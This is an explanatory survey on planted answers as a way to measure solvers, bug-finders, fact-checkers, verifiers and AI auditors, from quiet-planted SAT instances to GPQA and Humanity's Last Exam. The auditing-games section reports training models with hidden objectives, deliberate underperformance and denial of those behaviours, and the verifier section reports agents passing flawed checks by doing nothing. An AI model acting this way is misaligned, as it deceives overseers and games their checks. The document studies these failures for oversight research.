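"Hard" in the table means that nobody knows a fast algorithm. Much of this analysis uses the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that does not amount to proof, but mathematicians have since proved an important part of it for colouring. *Planting colourings silently* (2014) shows that, under certain conditions, if an event's probability tends to zero in planted networks, it also tends to zero in unplanted ones. The event can be a solver's failure, so a solver that colours almost all large planted networks within some time limit must also colour almost all large unplanted ones within it. *On the number of solutions in random graph k-colouring* (2016) extends the comparison, when there are enough colours, up to the number of links at which it becomes possible to tell whether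 somebody planted a colouring. *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity* (2018) proves a similar result for networks whose links join more than two points.

These theorems are weaker than the match condition in a way that affects scoring, because they apply only to success rates that approach 0% or 100% as the networks grow. A solver that succeeds on 60% of planted networks could therefore have a somewhat different success rate on unplanted ones.

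The 2009 analysis also doesn't cover random SAT. In a random formula, some variables happen to appear more often with "not" than without it, and typical solutions tend to make those variables false. A solution the builder chose by flipping coins, in a formula with balanced signs, doesn't have this tendency, so it isn't typical.

### Measuring how well a solution is hidden

For SAT, Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, offer a scale. Let y be a pattern of literals, with −1 for true and 1 for false, and let Q(y) be the probability that the builder draws a clause with that pattern. The *distribution complexity* r is the size of the smallest non-empty set S of positions in the clause for which

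Σ Q(y) ∏ yᵢ ≠ 0

where the sum runs over all patterns y and the product over the positions i in S. In words, r is the smallest number of literals that a solver must look at together to see any bias. For the 3-SAT recipes above, r is 1 with seven patterns, 2 with six and 3 with only odd ones. The mixed recipe has r = 2, because its pairs agree 47% of the time and not 50%.

Longer clauses allow r = 3 without reducing the formula to linear equations. In Feldman and colleagues' example with four literals per clause, each pattern with one true literal has probability 3/32, each with two has 2/32, each with three has 1/32, and the all-true pattern has 4/32. Any one literal is then true half the time, and any two are both true a quarter of the time, just as in an unplanted formula. The planting shows only when at least three literals are considered together. Any three are all true with probability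 5/32, compared with 4/32 in an unplanted formula.

Known algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses to find the planted solution, where n is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables and r = 3, that is about a million clauses, or 100 per variable, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unplanted formulas with four literals per clause stop having solutions at around ten clauses per variable. Near that boundary, there are far too few clauses for these algorithms to find the planted solution.

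Feldman and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for *statistical algorithms*, which estimate averages over many clauses and do not work with the exact formula. This class includes versions of simulated annealing and most standard approaches to convex optimisation, but not Gaussian elimination. An early draft conjectured that the bound held for every algorithm, except on recipes that elimination obviously solves. Applebaum and Lovett disproved this with a method that fixes some variables before eliminating. Feldman and colleagues now conjecture that the bound holds for all efficient algorithms if the builder adds a small share of completely random clauses. This gives better protection, but the planted solution will break some of those clauses, so the builder can no longer guarantee that a solution exists.

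Planting only one solution can also make a formula unrealistic, since unplanted formulas below the boundary have many solutions. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) shows how to plant several solutions that differ in whatever ways the builder chooses. The older recipe chooses the pattern of "nots" independently of which variables are in the clause. It cannot plant two solutions that differ in exactly as many variables as a clause has literals, because some clause it could draw would always be false under the second solution. The new method lets the pattern depend on the variables.

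The construction is based on an error-correcting code, a set of strings of 0s and 1s in which any two differ in at least r places. Each row of the code's defining matrix picks out some of the clause's literals, and the builder chooses whether an odd or even number of them is true. One of the two choices always makes the clause hold for at least half of the planted solutions it didn't yet hold for. With 15 planted solutions, the first row leaves at most 7, the second 3, the third 1 and the fourth none. In general, t rows allow 2^t − 1 solutions.

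Planting more solutions makes them harder to hide. For clauses with seven literals, standard codes allow one solution with r = 7, seven solutions with r = 4, or 15 solutions with r = 3. As r falls, so does the number of clauses that statistical algorithms need, from about n^3.5 to n² to n^1.5. Ahmadi and colleagues say their formulas were among the hardest that a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, used to test solvers. Gaussian elimination still works on them unless the builder adds noise.

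### Planted spin-glass problems

Physicists face a harder version of the checking problem with spin glasses, which are models of magnets whose parts pull in conflicting directions. In an Ising problem, each spin points up or down, and the solver looks for the arrangement with the lowest energy. A solver that finds an arrangement with very low energy usually cannot show that no lower one exists. Researchers testing quantum computers and other new hardware on these problems therefore plant the lowest-energy arrangement in advance.

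In *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023), Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues object that quiet planting guarantees hardness only for typical problems with very many variables, while the hardware they want to test handles small and medium problems. They also list weaknesses in other methods. One common approach solves small problems and joins them together, but a solver may be able to spot the pieces. Another builds the problem from loops of conflicting spins, but solvers that flip whole clusters of spins can identify the loops.

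Their alternative borrows from the McEliece cryptosystem, an encryption scheme from 1978. The builder encodes a secret message of k bits as a longer string of N bits, using a scrambled error-correcting code, and then flips t of the N bits. Each bit of the result becomes one term in the energy of an Ising problem with k spins. The original message violates exactly t terms. Any two encoded messages differ in at least 2t + 1 places, so every other arrangement violates more than t terms. The builder therefore knows the unique best arrangement, but anyone without the private key would have to break the encryption to find it. For the smallest key size that the scheme's designers propose for real use, Mandrà and colleagues estimate that the attack they tested would take over 10²² years on one of the world's largest supercomputers.

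On problems with 16 to 28 spins, the time taken by parallel tempering, a leading general method for spin glasses, grew as 2^k, no better than trying every arrangement. Stern's algorithm, a known attack on the encryption, was about 100 times faster even with 16 spins, and on larger problems its time grew as about 2^(0.061N). Both times grow exponentially, but that of Stern's algorithm grows much more slowly, so these problems too are far harder for some solvers than for others.

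Cryptography offers evidence of difficulty that quiet planting lacks, because people have been trying to break the McEliece scheme for decades. But that doesn't make its problems a good match for any particular target. A device that fails on every encrypted message might still do well on the scheduling problems its owner cares about, so neither result would tell us much about the other. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) tries to come closer to practical problems by multiplying two numbers and asking the solver to recover them. The resulting constraints, unlike random ones, connect distant parts of the problem, as they do in many real computations. This is a reason to expect some resemblance to practical problems, but it is far from showing that the two are equally hard.

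There is some evidence that results on random problems carry over to practical ones. Achlioptas and colleagues mention a fairly direct correlation, in solver competitions, between performance on hard random problems and on real ones. This correlation can help someone choose a solver, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the solver will miss a solution in, say, a formula describing a new computer chip. The proofs for colouring can support such an estimate, at least in the limit of large networks, because they start from the exact probability of every target network. Nobody can write down these probabilities for chip designs or unsolved research questions, so a builder there has to rely on weaker arguments, such as showing that solvers cannot tell the two sets of tasks apart.

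## Planted errors in code, research reports and trained models

Planted solutions test whether a solver can find an answer that exists, but a software tester, fact-checker or safety auditor does not know how many mistakes there are to find. A short list of findings could mean that the work is good or that the checker is bad. One remedy is to insert mistakes on purpose and count how many the checker finds. Finding these planted errors is a proxy for the target task of finding the unknown real ones.

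### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose someone plants S errors in a program, and testers find s of them along with n real errors. If the testers find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, that rate is s/S, and the number of real errors the program started with is about

n ÷ (s/S) = n·S/s

If a review finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 24 × 50/40 = 30, which leaves an estimated six unfound.

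The testers found 80% of the planted errors, but they may have found a different share of the real ones. The table gives the estimate if they found real errors at other rates. In every row, they found 40 planted errors and 24 real ones.

| Share of real errors the testers find | Real errors at the start | Real errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 | 1 |
| 80%, the same as for planted errors | 30 | 6 |
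| 40%, half the rate for planted errors | 60 | 36 |
| 20% | 120 | 96 |

Luck affects the estimate much less than the assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. The testers might have found a few more or fewer of the 50 planted errors by chance, but that would typically leave the estimate between about 26 and 35. Planting 500 errors would narrow this range but wouldn't help show which row of the table is correct.

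### Mutants and injected bugs

Programmers can plant errors by hand or have software do it. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and programmers see whether their tests fail on each altered version, or mutant. Andrews (2005) compared both kinds of planted error with known real faults in several programs. The mutants resembled the real faults, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than the real ones. Planting such faults would make a program look worse than it is, as in the first row of the table.

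*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024; first published in 2014) presented a larger comparison, using 357 real faults from five open-source applications. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. The correlation remained after the analysis controlled for how much of the code the tests ran, which could have explained it because tests that run more code find more of both. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants. The remaining faults included wrong algorithms and missing code, which a small edit can't easily imitate.

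*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* used a stricter comparison, based on how many tests failed and why. Only about 10% of the 32,002 mutants it examined were strongly coupled to one of its 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

As with the solver competitions, a correlation between detection rates for mutants and real faults can guide a choice between sets of tests but cannot show how many errors they miss. If every set found real faults at exactly half the rate of mutants, the correlation would be perfect, but the seeding formula would still underestimate the errors remaining. For a set that caught 80% of mutants and 24 of 60 real faults, the formula would give six remaining errors when there were 36.

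Something like this seems to happen with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs until it misbehaves. Researchers often compare fuzzers using LAVA, a tool that injects bugs into existing programs. One popular LAVA test set contains three small programs with a few dozen injected bugs each and a fourth with more than 2,000. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that these bugs might not resemble bugs in ordinary software, since they follow a simple pattern and relatively simple techniques can find all of them.

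Comparison splitting is one such technique. Suppose a bug is triggered only if four bytes of the input equal a particular value. Guessing all four bytes at once could take over four billion attempts. But if the fuzzer splits the check into four one-byte checks and can detect when it has passed each one, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers could find LAVA bugs effectively with techniques like this. In the same experiments, the fuzzers did not rediscover natural bugs that earlier work had reported, despite similar computing resources. Updates to LAVA made its bugs harder to find, but the bugs still differed significantly from natural ones. A fuzzer that finds 80% of LAVA bugs could therefore belong in one of the lower rows of the table.

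### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train and test an AI code reviewer. The company trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from human contractors, who sometimes missed bugs in the code they rated. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques to help these contractors.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They could run an AI critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project.

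For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already pointed out. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on the natural ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

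The natural and inserted bugs also differed in how the researchers chose them, so the comparison does not show that planting made the AI look better than it was. Every natural bug was one that a person had caught before, which favours human reviewers. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. Neither set represents the bugs that matter most here, which are natural ones that contractors had missed.

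Another experiment came closer to those. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, but CriticGPT did find real mistakes that people had overlooked.

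Training on planted errors also had a drawback, because a checker can improve on them while neglecting some natural errors. One version of CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Yet critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

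The researchers also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the editing left no obvious marks. Small models struggled, and larger ones did better. However, a model can succeed by noticing the bug itself, so the test does not show whether planted bugs look like natural ones. McAleese and colleagues concluded that planted and natural bugs were quite different and suggested training models to insert the kind of subtle errors that models actually make.

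### Hidden errors in research reports

A planted error can also imitate a mistake that a model has actually made. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep research reports, the long surveys of published work that AI agents write to answer a question. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and a specialist may need hours to check a single claim.

The researchers first read a set of these reports and classified the errors. The agent made some errors when collecting sources, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper. It made others in analysis, such as misreading a number, or in generalising, such as dropping a qualification. The researchers then introduced the same kinds of error into genuine sentences. In a report on antibiotic resistance, they swapped the names of two papers so each was credited with the other's finding. They also changed the frequency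 of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a report on language learning, they changed perseverance from one factor in listening scores to the primary factor.

This method takes little work because the builder only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The researchers also selected some narrow claims that the cited sources clearly supported, so that a checker could not succeed by rejecting every claim.

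The participants were PhD students who had published in the field. Each proposed six research questions and then checked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. About a quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests, and they knew their full pay depended on passing them. They still judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

That figure is easy to misread. Of the 143 hidden test claims, 120 were planted errors, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the test set's other claims were unsupported. A single accuracy figure from the hidden claims is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on the reports themselves, as an example with two invented groups of specialists shows.

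| | Planted errors caught | Supported claims accepted | Accuracy on hidden claims | Accuracy if 27% of claims are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 66 of 120 | 21 of 23 | 60.8% | 82% |
| Group B | 71 of 120 | 16 of 23 | 60.8% | 67% |

Even this calculation assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. Some of the natural errors that Huang and colleagues describe, such as a preference figure credited to a drug trial that had not finished, are similar to the planted ones. Others are vaguer. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to a scheduling problem, and the specialist could only mark the claim inconclusive because no review established whether it was. The planted errors are clearer. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

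The specialists then reviewed the same claims in three more rounds, each time seeing the verdict and reasoning of a stronger AI agent. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes they had made on claims the agent judged correctly, and gave up only four correct answers because of the agent. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong, so the improvement depended on the agent being right. If agents spot an altered number more easily than an exaggerated conclusion, the specialists' final labels on the rest of the report will be less accurate than 90.9%.

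### Near-miss solutions for automatic verifiers

Developers increasingly use programs called verifiers to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Verifiers have bugs, and an agent trained to satisfy a faulty one may learn to exploit the fault. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers with *near-misses*, which are wrong solutions that are almost correct. The researchers make them by removing one step from a known correct solution or changing one value slightly. They also make harmless changes, such as looking up a record one extra time, to check that the verifier still accepts a correct solution in an unfamiliar form.

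They applied this to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, which tests AI customer-service agents. On 89 tasks, the official verifier rejected every near-miss. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on those 33 tasks, and about 87% across all 122. On the remaining 24 tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. On 23 of those, that is the only check, so the agent receives full marks.

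On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the researchers automatically damaged correct solutions by cutting scripts short, changing numbers or deleting parts of files. The official tests rejected 89 of the 133 damaged versions and accepted 44. When the researchers examined the 44 by hand, they found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. Some of the cuts, for example, had removed only a line that printed a message. The tests therefore caught 89 of 99 actual errors, or 90%. Counting every damaged version as an error would have put the rate at 67%.

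The same mistake would affect the seeding formula. If the ten planted errors that the testers missed in the earlier example were all harmless, the testers found every planted change that was actually an error. The estimate would then fall from 30 real errors to 24, all of which the testers had already found.

Verifiers have to be tested on correct solutions as well as near-misses, because a verifier that rejects everything catches every planted error. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes new verifiers. These verifiers rejected 89% of the damaged Terminal-Bench solutions that failed the official tests. They also rejected, or gave no verdict on, 55% of the correct reference solutions, which a test with only planted errors would have missed.

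For a separate audit, the researchers used an AI agent to search for defects in official verifiers. They first tried it on a verifier without defects and on one with a planted defect, and it got both right. They then ran it on 82 verifiers from another benchmark, where it reported 723 problems. A second agent, told to reject any report it had doubts about, kept 158. In most of the rejected reports, the first agent had exaggerated a problem or objected to something the designers had intended. The two initial tests had not revealed this tendency. The researchers could settle 38 of the remaining reports by running a solution, and 36 of those were correct.

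One of these verifiers processed customer transactions and gave full marks even to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". That solution is very different from a correct one with a single step missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge than the ones they constructed. This is especially likely if an agent has learned what the verifier fails to check.

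### Auditing games

A trained model can have a flaw that is harder to define than a bug, such as a tendency to favour one country's interests when discussing policy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that naturally occurring cases are hard to study because researchers often do not know the truth about them. In an *auditing game*, one team therefore trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another team tries to discover it. Researchers call the altered models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study instead of humans.

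*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Such games are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate.

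Each of these models has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

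With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. But the method of planting mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and then on examples of replies that admitted nothing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and then with a method that also penalised confessions. Both types had the same 14 behaviours.

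It is unclear which type, if either, resembles a model that developed a bad objective without anyone intending it. Sheshadri and colleagues say planted behaviours may be easier to find, because training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of the model. They cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studied 33 altered models. An investigator can run the original and altered models on unrelated text, subtract one model's internal activity from the other's and translate the difference into words, which may reveal what the extra training was about.

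Training a flaw into a model can leave clues that auditors can find without looking inside the model. One behaviour planted in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by conversing with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A flaw that arose gradually from many kinds of training data might leave no such clue.

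Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some published model organisms had lost general abilities during training. In one pair of models that showed the planted behaviour equally often, one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. The researchers tested 19 models with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Testing the tool on a damaged model could therefore make it look less useful than it would be on a healthy one.

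Wang and colleagues recommend moving the altered model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The planted behaviour and any damage to the model's other abilities are strongest at q = 1 and disappear at q = 0. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour while restoring those abilities. This makes the model more like an ordinary one, but it does not show that the behaviour is stored the way a natural flaw would be. Nobody has a large enough set of known natural flaws to make that comparison.

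Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditing tools on models built in many ways, because nobody knows which kind will most resemble future systems. The choice of test models affects how much reassurance an audit can give. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of hiding a bad objective, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor detects hidden objectives 51.3% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to 8%. If objectives that arise naturally are harder to find than any of the planted ones, it stays closer to 10%.

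## GPQA and other questions that only experts can answer

Task builders who cannot plant an answer can sometimes get one from an expert. Most people are as unable to judge an answer to a hard organic chemistry question as they are to judge a proof of an open conjecture, but a chemist can judge the chemistry answer. Researchers can therefore have a non-expert rely on an AI system they cannot check, then use the expert's answer to find out how well that person did.

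### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed using such tasks to practise supervising AI. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group grades the result. Cotra called the design *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The experts must not help until the grading, since no expert will be able to help with a system that outperforms them all.

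Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge, but it tended to write whatever a random internet user might have written. People without medical training would have to get its best advice without consulting a doctor, and doctors would then grade that advice. This tests the non-experts and the model together. The hope is that if a method lets laypeople supervise a model that has more medical knowledge than they do, it will also let doctors supervise one that has more than any doctor.

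In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model and another 100 alone. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn mostly from practice exams for students and professionals. The other answered questions about short stories from QuALITY. Each story was about 5,000 words and the time limit was five minutes, so participants couldn't read a whole story, but the model had the full text.

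| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier publications | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams beat both the people and the model, but they were sometimes very confident and wrong. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY ones. Without an answer key, nobody would have known that about a fifth of the most confident MMLU answers were wrong.

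The experiment was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues found almost no improvement between the first and second halves of the session, but they still list this feedback as a limitation. They also excluded one person from each of the two groups of five. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the model, so they could not serve as non-experts. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

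One reader of Cotra's proposal doubted that sandwiching would produce a solution soon. The reader argued that a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract is already in the non-expert's position, and that after centuries of practice, an owner who also knows contract law would still usually get a better contract.

### How GPQA was built

Bowman and colleagues did not allow web searches, which could have settled many ordinary exam questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, partly so that sandwiching experiments could allow web searches. It consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people outside the field should fail to answer correctly even with a search engine.

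People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject wrote the questions and explained the answers. Another expert in the same field attempted each question and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert attempted the new version. Finally, three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, tried it with full access to the web except for AI assistants.

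Writers earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and when non-experts answered incorrectly. A question so obscure or ambiguous that everyone got it wrong therefore earned its writer less than one that only non-experts got wrong. Experts and non-experts earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave the non-experts a reason to keep searching.

Experts chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time. Non-experts did so 34% of the time, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would have given 25%. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39%, which put it between the two groups.

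An expert score of 65% raises some doubt about the answer key. The score rises to 74% if we discount clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. The other 26% could include questions with wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions, and questions too far from the expert's own speciality. Experts who had just read the question writer's explanation may also have been too ready to concede a mistake.

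Rein and colleagues released three nested versions of GPQA. The extended set has 546 questions, and the main set of 448 leaves out those that seemed too doubtful or too easy. The Diamond set has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This selection makes the answer key more reliable but the recorded human scores misleading. If the average non-expert has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, half the time at most one of three non-experts will get it right, so the question could easily enter the Diamond set with a recorded non-expert score of 33% or zero. Measuring how non-experts do on the Diamond questions requires testing new non-experts.

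Frontier models soon scored highly on GPQA. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, described them as reaching or exceeding human level on it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

Once models saturate a set of expert questions, the questions become less useful for testing human supervision as well as for ranking models. If a model outperforms the experts, a non-expert can get an excellent score by copying its answers, so the score no longer shows whether that person could have caught a mistake. Researchers can still use the questions by making the model argue for a wrong answer, as in *debate*, a proposed method of supervision in which a model argues both sides of a question in front of a human judge. But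 the mistake is then planted, and a judge who spots it may not spot the mistakes the model makes when it is asked for the right answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

When models outgrew tests like GPQA, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The tasks include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a certain bone supports in a hummingbird (Riemer and Peter, 2026).

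Unlike GPQA's builders, the organisers kept a question only if leading models of the time failed it. They also checked which questions AI search tools could answer, and removed any whose answers were easy to find on the web.

At launch, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, according to Scale AI. By April 2025, the best score on the questions without images was 18.6%, in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% in tests published in February 2026, and by August Claude Fable 5 had scored 55.5% in Artificial Analysis's tests.

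Flaws in the exam account for some of the missing marks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depended on whether the solver assumed a maximum of one million or ten million loading cycles. Both are standard choices, but the key accepted only the answer based on ten million.

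The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final review by the team's own experts. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three-quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the auditors lacked the expertise to decide.

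GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the text-only questions before the corrections and 43.3% after. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, a 38-point gain on the changed questions raised its overall score by 10 points, so about 26% of the text-only questions must have changed.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, so the repaired questions were easier for it than the rest of the exam. The gap was wider for a weaker model, Grok 4.1, which scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the others. We would expect this if many of the faulty questions had entered the exam only because their keys were wrong. Other explanations are possible. The auditors used models to suggest some of the repairs, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give. The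 unchanged questions may also include many of the uncertain ones, on which a model can be marked wrong without having made a mistake.

### What a filter based on model failures keeps

A filter that keeps the questions models fail will almost certainly keep a question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers it correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models never give the keyed answers to those 50. The table shows what remains before any human review.

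| Share of sound questions that models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Questions with wrong keys kept | Share of the test with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of the questions that pass the filter. Experts can review those questions, but this takes much more work than the original error rate of 5% would suggest. The audits show that many faulty questions got through the review for Humanity's Last Exam.

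The same effect can help find mistakes. Before comparing models on several statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) picked out every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Manual review of these questions found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. A filter that kept only the questions models failed would have removed most of that exam and probably kept the two questions with wrong answers in the key.

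Even with a perfect key, the filter favours questions that the particular models used happen to get wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of the submitted questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the questions that A misses, B will still score 60%, while A will score 0% unless its answers change. B will look far better, though the two are equally good. Real models share many mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. But some of the rise in scores after early 2025 could have happened even if the newer models were no better than the old ones and just made different mistakes. This can't explain the whole rise, because models also improved enormously on GPQA, whose builders selected questions by testing people.

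Artificial Analysis (2026) applies a milder filter to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also got the other 30 right, its score on the full set would be (30 + 0.72 × 40)/70, or 84%. Anyone using either score to predict accuracy on uncheckable physics questions needs a reason to think those questions resemble the set that the score covers.

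Humanity's Last Exam now has an official refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both the models and the questions had improved, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase over 55.5%. For comparison, the corrections by Zhai and colleagues raised the same models' scores by about eight to eleven points.

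HLE-Diamond also divides its questions equally between reasoning and knowledge, which gives some idea of how much the mix matters. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 scored 50%. If the target questions were 90% reasoning, reweighting these scores would give Claude about 76% and GPT-6 about 75%, almost closing the gap between them. If the target questions were 90% knowledge, it would give Claude 60% and GPT-6 53%.

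### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with human non-experts are slow, and they stop working once models overtake the experts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much stronger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

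PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak labels, "supervisor" is the accuracy of the weak model, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these are 75%, 60% and 90%, the PGR is 0.5. If the strong model copies all the weak model's judgements, including its errors, the PGR is zero.

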